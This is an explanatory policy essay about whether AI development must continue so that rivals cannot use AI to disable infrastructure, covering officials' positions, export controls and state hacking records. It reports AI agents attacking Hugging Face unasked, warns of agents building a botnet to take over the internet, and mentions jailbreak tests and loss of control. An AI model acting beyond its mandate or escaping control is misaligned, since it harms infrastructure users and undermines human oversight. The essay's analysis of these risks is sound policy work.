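# The case for continuing AI development to keep adversaries from gaining the power to disable digital infrastructure

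## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to succeed?

Electricity, drinking water, hospitals, banking and telephone service are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger a society. They all depend on computers, which hostile governments can break into. Some governments, AI companies and analysts conclude that work on more powerful AI must continue despite its risks, because a rival that got ahead could use AI to shut these systems down. This claim, here called "the infrastructure argument," has no settled name. It concerns frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

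The shortest version of the argument is one sentence in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The sentence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese laboratory had reached that model's level before an American one did, *2028* argues, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and links them together without human help, and could have used it to "further penetrate critical American infrastructure".

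The word "further" implies that Chinese hackers are already inside some of these networks. "Penetrate" is weaker than "disable", since a hacker can read a utility's email without stopping its pumps. Anthropic moves from penetration to disruption later in the paper, in an imagined 2028 where Chinese military hackers have gained enough access to disrupt essential functions of society. The sentence also describes something that did not happen, because an American company built such a model first. The evidence therefore has to come from what hackers have done without such a model and from what such models do in tests.

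Any government could make this argument. Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten critical information infrastructure (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*). If the reasoning is sound for the United States, it also applies to China, and each government's decision to continue developing AI gives the other a reason to do the same.

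### The terms

A water company has office computers for email, payroll and bills, known as information technology, or IT. It also has operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Hackers who get into the office network can steal billing records. But they can stop the water only by reaching the computers that run the pumps, or by doing so much damage in the office that the company shuts down the plant.

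Intruders often get into a network through a software flaw. If the people who could fix the flaw do not know about it, it is called a zero-day, and no patch exists. Intruders do not have to break anything right away. They can gain hidden access to a network in peacetime and keep it so that they can disrupt the network later, for instance in a war. This is called pre-positioning.

AI matters here because a model that is great at building software is equally great at finding and exploiting the holes in it, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*. A laboratory that builds a better programming assistant therefore also builds a better hacking tool, and a government cannot easily forbid one while allowing the other. AI is also becoming part of the target. According to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, it is fast becoming integral to the core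 functioning of American critical infrastructure, and adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

The lead is the number of months by which one country's best models precede equally capable models elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The American advantage looks much larger when measured in compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. 80,000 Hours puts that advantage at roughly sixteen to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one and argues that this, rather than a few months of research, is the real American edge.

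Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce some of its abilities, narrows the lead. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run it, alter it or remove its safeguards. If a Chinese company publishes a model with strong hacking skills, criminals and small states get it on the same day as the Chinese army. It is unclear how often this will happen. Anthropic said in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves, whereas 80,000 Hours still describes most of them as giving their best models away.

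Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A pause is a halt to the training of more capable models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls for pacing, in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something narrower in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would set thresholds at which the automation of AI research becomes dangerous, and give companies that cross one incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes pacing from withholding a finished model from the public, because withholding a model lets capabilities inside the laboratory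 keep growing.

The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* includes a complaint from the AI sceptic Ed Zitron that nobody has given a substantive explanation of what "slowdown" means. There are now several conflicting explanations. This matters because the strength of the argument depends heavily on whether the delay is one month or two years.

### The six premises

The conclusion that development must continue without slowing follows only if all of these are true:

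1. Adversaries want the power to disable infrastructure, and could use it.
2. Frontier AI adds materially to that power.
3. Being ahead in AI protects a country's infrastructure, and does so better than other means.
4. Slowing down would lose the lead.
5. Continuing averts more harm than it causes.
6. Mutual restraint cannot be had, or cannot be trusted.

A government may want the power to disable digital infrastructure and be able to use it, yet hold back for fear of reprisal. VandeHei and Allen talked to more than fifty leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who all said that attacks on business and critical infrastructure will be constant over the next eighteen months. These leaders are well informed, but this is a forecast. It covers "smaller bad actors" as well as America's rivals, and a lead over China is poor protection against a criminal gang with a downloaded model.

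Judging what AI adds means comparing hackers who have it with the same hackers working without it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) suggests that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it had a system that could carry out sophisticated attacks on American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect those attacks, counter them or recover from them. The advantage would come from that specific gap, and ranking one place higher on a general leaderboard would not show that the gap exists.

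According to Anthropic, a lead in AI protects people in two ways: defenders use the better models to leave attackers fewer openings, and an overwhelming advantage deters aggression. The first depends on a defensive head start, a period in which defenders have an AI capability that attackers lack and can use it to find and fix flaws. This period helps only if somebody makes the repairs, and VandeHei and Allen think there are too many flaws across government and business for even a well-staffed effort to succeed. The argument also requires that AI development improve safety more than other uses of the same money and attention. Spare transformers, manual controls, or cutting the connection between a utility's offices and its plant might improve it more.

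The claim that a slowdown would lose America's lead has obvious appeal when that lead is short. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Whether he is right depends on how long the slowdown lasts and whether Chinese laboratories would keep their present speed without American models to learn from.

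Continuing AI development also carries risks, and some closely resemble the attacks that the argument's advocates fear. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents pursuing goals that nobody gave them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That scenario involves no foreign enemy. Anyone who makes the infrastructure argument has to weigh the risk of such an accident against the risk of a Chinese attack.

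Mutual restraint can fail because China refuses it, or because China agrees and then cheats, so it is important to have verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Rivals who cannot trust each other may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week, applies the term to Anthropic, which would fall behind OpenAI if it alone slowed down. He thinks humanity might well benefit if all the American laboratories slowed down together, but America would probably fall behind China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate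 restraint. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have to give all six together about a 26 per cent chance. The premises are not independent, and most are matters of degree, so the figure only illustrates why it isn't enough for each premise to sound likely on its own. An advocate could fairly reply that people insure their houses without expecting a fire, and that even a modest chance of a national blackout could justify a large effort to prevent it. But a modest chance of losing control of an AI system would justify a large effort too, and that effort might well consist of slowing AI development.

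### When one premise fails

The argument needs the premise that slowing down would lose the lead, and whether that is true depends on the length of the delay. Suppose an American laboratory is due to have a model in January that can break into the software controlling power grids, and the best Chinese laboratory is due to match it in July. If the American laboratory slows down by four months, it gets there in May, still two months ahead. The conclusion that development must not slow then does not follow, even if every other premise is true. If the delay is eight months, the American model arrives in September, two months after the Chinese one, and the premise holds.

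With the shorter delay, the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that developers should continue more slowly but never slow by more than the lead allows. This is close to Amodei's position. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was arguing that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also argued that developers had to slow down enough to get through the next period safely.

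A defender of full speed can answer that a two-month lead is worth much less than a six-month one. If utilities need six months to repair the flaws found with the new model, the four-month slowdown leaves them too little time to finish before China catches up, even though the United States is still ahead. This is a good answer, and it makes the case for speed depend on how fast utilities make repairs, which has little to do with the race with China.

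The July date may also change. ChinaTalk gives the example of American laboratories holding their models back for an extra six months. If learning from those models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese laboratories, they lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change. That conclusion depends on how much Chinese laboratories gain from American models, which is an estimate.

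The weaker conclusion, "continue, but more slowly", only works if some lead is large enough to allow slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, the implicit answer was the larger the better. If no lead is ever large enough, the weaker conclusion is in practice the same as "continue".

What the argument supports also depends on which premise is false. If being ahead does not protect infrastructure, the argument supports neither fast nor slow development. If a trustworthy agreement with China is within reach, the argument supports continuing only until the two governments sign it. In either case, people would still have other reasons to develop AI, such as medicine, economic growth and military strength, but those reasons need separate arguments.

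### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

Mythos Preview made a hypothetical danger real in April, and that month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called it a breakthrough in the AI race with China (The Star, 2026, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Jasmine Sun, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, described how alarm over the attack merged with public anger about data centres. Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September. Two days later President Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the essay, spoke of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times. The argument continued in December, when experts at a panel on AI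 and catastrophic risk warned that AI could make attacks on critical infrastructure faster and harder to defend against (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*).

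## Who makes the argument, and how much does each version justify?

Nearly everyone in the American dispute agrees that China must not take the lead in AI, but they disagree about how to prevent it. President Trump and his allies refuse to impose any slowdown. Anthropic, in its paper *2028*, wants to extend the American lead to a year or two, mainly by cutting off China's access to chips and models. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, wants a longer lead so that banks, hospitals and power grids have time to make repairs. Dario Amodei wants similar controls on China but also wants American companies to use part of the lead to slow down. Only Trump and his allies argue for speed, and their argument has the least to do with infrastructure.

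### Refusing to slow down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the starkest statement, at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September. According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that even America's large defence budget would fail to protect the country. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him rejecting a pause: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

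Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, went on television on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. He told CNN that Congress should not impose an "emergency moratorium". On NBC he accepted the need for some guardrails, but said that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat, as Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. If the government began to regulate, he warned, "China will overlap us", a line that Murphy (2026) took up in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. By 28 September he was talking less about guardrails. Heavy regulation would "lose the race to China", he said, and opposition to new data centres was a "Chinese psyop", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*

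Trump claimed in a post on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (reproduced in TechRadar, *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*). He later attributed the whole debate to America being so far ahead, and added "Don't kill the Golden Goose" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*).

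None of these remarks explains how a lead in AI would help China disable a water plant or a power station. Bessent was talking about military defence, and Johnson about national security in general. To get the infrastructure argument from them, a listener has to assume that AI greatly increases what hackers can do and that being ahead in AI protects against this.

These three men could have made a better case for refusing. Nobody knows in advance which capability will matter. AI now helps build the next AI, so a small delay could grow into a large one. Congress might also be slow to repeal a law it had passed in a panic, even if a Chinese laboratory surged ahead. A government that believed all this could reasonably refuse to commit to any slowdown.

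Johnson's objection is narrower than his language suggests. He told CNN that AI companies can halt their work at any time, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, said that the big laboratories should pace themselves without the government. But if slowing down would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or a few chief executives agreed to it. Johnson could answer that companies can drop a voluntary slowdown overnight, but that is a reason to prefer voluntary pacing to compulsory pacing, and it doesn't support the claim that America must go as fast as it can. Voluntary pacing may also need the government's help, since Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without it.

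The administration's record on chips is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim. By September Trump was open to selling China the H200, an advanced AI chip from Nvidia. His administration had held back from tougher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia, and had not put sanctions on Chinese companies that copied American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The administration had an understandable reason, since China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centres use many Chinese components.

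Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit. By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as falling between deal-making with China and firm enforcement, with some middle path the most likely outcome.

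If nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead, concerns about rare earths should not outweigh concerns about chips. The administration evidently sees a Chinese lead as one serious danger to be weighed against others. It may well be right, but then the danger of an AI accident should be weighed too.

### Seeking a lasting lead

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May, four months before its chief executive called for slowing down. *2028* estimates the American lead at "at least several months" and recommends locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, China doesn't match a new American model's abilities until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

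In Anthropic's bad scenario, America still has the best models, but Chinese hackers can disrupt essential functions. So by Anthropic's own account, America's lead has to be long to protect anyone's power supply.

Anthropic asks the government for three things:

1. Stop China from getting American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.
2. Deter distillation, for instance with a law that makes clear it is illegal, and help American laboratories share information about it.
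3. Promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese companies do not become the world's suppliers.

It does not recommend that American laboratories train models faster. This fits its diagnosis that Chinese laboratories keep up by using American chips and learning from American models. If that is right, speed alone would do little to lengthen the lead, because Chinese laboratories would also learn more from each better American model.

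Infrastructure is only a small part of Anthropic's case. The company fears that AI could replace the human enforcers repressive governments have always depended on, and that an army could deploy a new model's abilities within weeks. It also expects a close race to lead companies to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to pass rules. A large US lead would reduce that pressure and give Washington more leverage in safety talks with Beijing.

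Anthropic supports its claim that Chinese laboratories are less careful with figures from 2025, when only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites an American government test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is worrying if the user is a criminal, but it matters much less for an attack by the Chinese army, which could train a model that never refuses its orders.

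*2028* also argues from repression and military power, so a reader could reject the infrastructure argument and still accept most of the paper. On its own, the infrastructure argument gives good reason to support the controls on chips and distillation. It gives much less reason to care about exports of American AI, which may deny customers to Chinese companies but do not fix a flaw in an American water company's network.

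The paper does not propose pacing, but it is compatible with it. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Trump, by contrast, has said "whoever wins AI, wins". If the contest has no finish line, a delay of a few months is less likely to be fatal, but the United States could also never safely stop worrying about its lead.

### Buying time for repairs

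McGuire's version is closest to the infrastructure argument itself. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, and used to work on technology at the National Security Council. After Mythos Preview arrived, he made his case in a Financial Times opinion article, *China's own Mythos is coming*.

McGuire's case rests on the time that America's lead gives it to prepare its defenses. He thought that China's best models were about seven months behind, which gave America about seven months to harden its entire digital infrastructure. In his view, stricter controls could extend the lead to 18 months or more, and each additional month would allow another bank, hospital or power grid to be secured in time.

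He proposes stricter controls than Anthropic does. He would end all exports of AI chips to China, including weaker ones such as the H200, and require export licences for large orders anywhere in the world. He would block Chinese companies from renting restricted chips over the internet and from using American models. He would also halt sales of equipment that can make advanced chips, including foreign equipment that relies on American technology. He gives no calculation for the 18 months, though he claims that China would trail by years without American and allied technology.

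This is an argument for slowing China, and it gives American laboratories little reason to hurry. If defenders get a model in April and China matches it in November, they have seven months to use it, whether an American company releases a stronger model in July or October. An earlier release could make defence harder. McGuire says defenders must update their defences with each new model release, so a utility with the same few engineers would have to start another round of repairs before finishing the last.

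American laboratories still can't delay the successor indefinitely. A stronger model will find flaws that the earlier one missed, and if a Chinese laboratory builds it first, attackers will learn of those flaws before defenders do. McGuire's argument therefore supports export controls, early access for defenders and a great deal of repair work. It is compatible with pacing as long as American laboratories stay far enough ahead to leave time for the repairs.

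McGuire does not think any of this rules out talking to Beijing. He notes that during the Cold War the United States kept its technology away from the Soviet nuclear programme but eventually shared the devices that prevent unauthorised launches.

### Slowing down within the lead

In "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, which led him to warn about a botnet.

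He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing either. They could learn a great deal from today's models, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, a step to which Anthropic has committed itself already.
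2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei is at least as tough on China as Bessent. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he agrees with the Treasury Secretary that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. He gives drones as his example rather than power cuts. NDTV reports that he urges democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by selling China no advanced chips and cracking down on smuggling and distillation. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish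 position on China", a remark that Shultz (2026) mocks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

Bessent and Amodei share a premise but reach opposite conclusions, because Amodei thinks America can use part of its lead to slow down. He would like an extra year or two, but he would not let American companies slow by more than their lead, which McGuire put at seven months. A full year is possible only if China slows down too or the lead grows. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would be about enough. Export controls are central to Amodei's plan because they would have to create most of the time he wants.

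But McGuire wants the same time for repairs. If the lead grew to 18 months and American companies then used 12 of them to slow down, defenders would have a six-month head start on each later model, less than the seven months McGuire already considers too short. An agreement by both countries to slow equally would avoid this conflict because it would preserve the lead.

Bauschard argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is only partly fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both possibilities. But Bauschard is right that the essay does not show how a better model would give China military domination, which would also require factories, energy, minerals and trained soldiers.

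In practice, the tough language may undermine the third step. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has labelled it a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats, though he admits that the study did not cover political leaders. The export controls may be a bigger obstacle than the language. In the article that NDTV carried, Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, says China would like Washington to remove such measures if Washington wants cooperation on AI.

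### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who warn about China sell AI or invest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page Washington Post advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told Trump just after his inauguration that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. Fight for the Future, a campaign group, told TechRadar that technology lobbyists have for more than a decade used China as a "boogeyman" to avoid regulation.

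Anthropic has a clear commercial interest here. A ban on distillation would protect its models from imitators, and cheap Chinese models threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. More exports of American AI would bring Anthropic customers.

Even a slowdown might benefit a company that is already ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. He reports that some people read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sells shares to the public, though he prefers to take it at face value. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion, telling reporters that so many companies were "begging the government to regulate them" that it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse".

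Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when people accused it of hype or of trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The company has tried to put caution before speed and profit, he writes, and it is letting in evaluators without waiting for its rivals. He also says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies are more likely to keep to a plan that doesn't put them at a commercial disadvantage, though cynics will read that phrase as self-interest.

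The accusations partly conflict. Fight for the Future thinks companies invoke China to escape regulation, while Vance suspects them of seeking regulation for their own advantage. Each may be true of some companies, but if critics can attribute both opposing regulation and asking for it to self-interest, the charge is little help in judging whether the danger is real.

Self-interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who have less to gain, and there is some on distillation. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency made the same accusation against Chinese developers in September, though China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On chips, the industry's interests conflict, because the controls Anthropic wants would cost Nvidia sales. There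 is much less outside evidence that a longer lead would protect digital infrastructure.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier laboratory to speed up or slow down, so their question is whether they can rely on a foreign model to protect their own hospitals and power grids. In June they saw how quickly access can be lost. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday. In between, the US Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access, apparently because of a jailbreak, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. McGuire said on the podcast that the restrictions covered users in other countries and foreign nationals inside the United States.

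The curbs were brief. Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, later said they were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026). But an American lead protects other countries only while Washington and the companies choose to share it. A hospital in Lyon that had started checking its software with Fable, for example, would have lost the tool within days because of a decision France had no part in.

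Defence Matters, a European publication, concludes from McGuire's article that Europe's banks, ports and energy systems face the same attackers as America's, yet Europe depends on decisions made in Washington and Silicon Valley. It suggests that keeping systems running may soon matter more for the EU than writing rules. But the Netherlands and Japan have leverage of their own, because China depends on their chipmaking machines. McGuire notes that in 2024 China bought more of one important type of machine from the Dutch company ASML than all other countries combined. A longer American lead therefore depends partly on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have no frontier model.

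China offers an alternative. Xi Jinping has called for a framework for governing AI among the countries of the Global South, and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. NDTV reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington hurried to make a counteroffer. No foreign official could switch off an open-weight model running on Egypt's own computers, which would be a great advantage over Fable. But attackers could download the model too, and if it ran in a data centre that Huawei had built, Egypt would still depend on a foreign company.

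For a country in this position, the infrastructure argument supports guaranteed access to foreign models, a reasonably good model that it can run itself, and repairs to its own networks. It gives no particular support to a faster American programme. A slower one might help, since Egyptian engineers also need time for repairs. But Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that other countries may have little influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing set the pace. Egypt would then have only as much time as those two governments allowed.

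## What can states already do to each other's infrastructure by hacking?

Even without AI, hackers working for governments have cut the power to hundreds of thousands of homes for a few hours and knocked out a country's largest mobile network for days. They have never caused a failure that covered a whole country and lasted for weeks. China might be able to cause one in a war, because Chinese hackers have had access to American utilities' computer networks for years. They are not publicly known to have used that access to shut anything down.

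A local outage affects one town, plant or district, usually for hours. A regional outage leaves a large part of a country without some service for days. A lasting national failure would leave most of a country without power, water or communications for weeks or longer. People who make the infrastructure argument often seem to have a lasting national failure in mind, though a regional outage could also do great harm if it came while an army was trying to move troops.

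### China's hidden access

In May 2023 the US government warned about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who had broken into utilities and transport systems in the United States and in Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) concludes from these break-ins, and a later one at American telephone companies, that China has moved beyond espionage and can now do strategic damage.

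In February 2024 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, which helps to protect American civilian networks, gave a fuller account. The hackers had entered organisations in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater, according to TSA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024). They had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were positioning themselves for "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in a major crisis or conflict with the United States, according to AHA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a notice to American hospitals.

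The agencies based their conclusion partly on the choice of victims. A small water utility has few secrets worth years of spying, but a military might want to be able to stop its pumps. The hackers also seemed to intend to stay, since they logged in with stolen passwords and used administrative tools already on the network, which made them look much like ordinary staff. They searched for ways to get from the office computers to the operational technology, and in one case they reached a control system.

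This is still an inference, since no agency has published a Chinese order to attack, and China denies that Volt Typhoon works for it. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans there took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning. A warning would make sense, because a threat can't deter a country that doesn't know about it.

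Volt Typhoon's intrusions at American military installations overseas gave China an opportunity for sabotage. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats them as proof that China can sabotage the installations. But a hacker in a plant's office network still has to reach the control computers, learn how that particular plant works and prepare commands that will do damage. To cause a national failure, Chinese hackers would have to do this at many plants and trigger the damage at about the same time. Nobody has shown publicly how much of that work they have done.

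The American government has poor visibility into Chinese hacking, and private companies have a clearer view, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' article *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. The article accompanied a longer report, *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026), which drew on a year of discussions among experts from government, the armed forces and industry. *The Cyber Gap* found that China is keeping dormant access to water, energy, telephone and transport systems, to gain leverage in peacetime and "wreak havoc during a conflict".

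Ferren and colleagues put much of the blame on the United States. Its companies sell and use poorly secured hardware and software, its utilities have invested too little in modern equipment, and government policy has been unsteady. American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. American hackers and courts have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but have done little to reduce China's overall capacity. In 2025, for example, the authorities removed Chinese malware from more than 4,000 American computers, and in August 2026 they seized platforms that hackers had used against NASA and the Federal Reserve.

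The poor visibility weakens both the reassuring conclusion and the alarming one. If Washington cannot see most of what China is doing, it may be missing far more access than it has found. It also can't be sure that the access it has found would work when China tried to use it.

The United States does similar things to China. After meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, President Trump told reporters he had said to Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". The Council on Foreign Relations complains that such remarks undermine deterrence by treating the two countries' conduct as equivalent. Chinese officials who make the infrastructure argument can also cite them.

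### The attacks on American water systems in 2026

Volt Typhoon has not caused disruption, but other hackers did in the summer of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. One Monday morning in late July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the water treatment plant had stopped. The town asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a backup tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow of water within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

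The hackers attacked more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks Target Water Systems in Multiple States* (2026). The number of affected states soon rose from seven to at least twelve, according to sources cited in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told people to boil their water after a pump station failed. Some places lost water pressure or had flooding, but officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

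The hackers used a simple method, and their targets were mostly programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Paganini (2026) explains in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of these controllers were connected to the internet through a cellular modem with no firewall. The hackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses so that the controllers dropped off the system. In some cases they also switched off alarms and automatic shutdowns, which could have hidden a dangerous fault from the staff.

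Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall other attacks that affected operations at so many targets at once. Even so, the attacks reached only a tiny part of the American water supply, roughly one in 1,500 public water systems if each target belonged to a different utility. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), out of about 152,000 public water systems nationwide, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

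This fragmentation gives the country some protection, because stopping the pumps in Braham doesn't affect the pumps in Boston. But these hackers found the same careless setup in many towns and could use the same trick in all of them. Utilities also depend on a few manufacturers, so a flaw in a widely used controller could let a hacker into many separate systems.

Officials suspected Iran but had not formally blamed it by late August. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April, seven agencies had attributed earlier attacks on such controllers to hackers affiliated with Iran. If Iran was responsible again, it managed this while far behind the leaders in AI, though CISA warned in August of hackers using an AI-written script.

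The campaign may have spread beyond water systems. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in August, and reports that they moved on to American electricity and telephone networks in September. But in November Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He added that poorly protected systems could still suffer devastating consequences.

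### What the worst attacks have cost

| Attack | Who was affected | How long | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | No reliable figure | Power the same day; control centres impaired for more than two months |
| Kyiv grid, December 2016 | Users of about a fifth of the city's power | About an hour | No reliable figure | The same night |
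| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies and agencies in dozens of countries | Days to weeks | More than $10 billion | About ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its computers |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Drivers across the south-eastern United States | About six days | $4.4 million ransom, plus wider losses | Several more days for fuel supplies to recover |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile subscribers | Several days | About $95 million in revenue | About a week |
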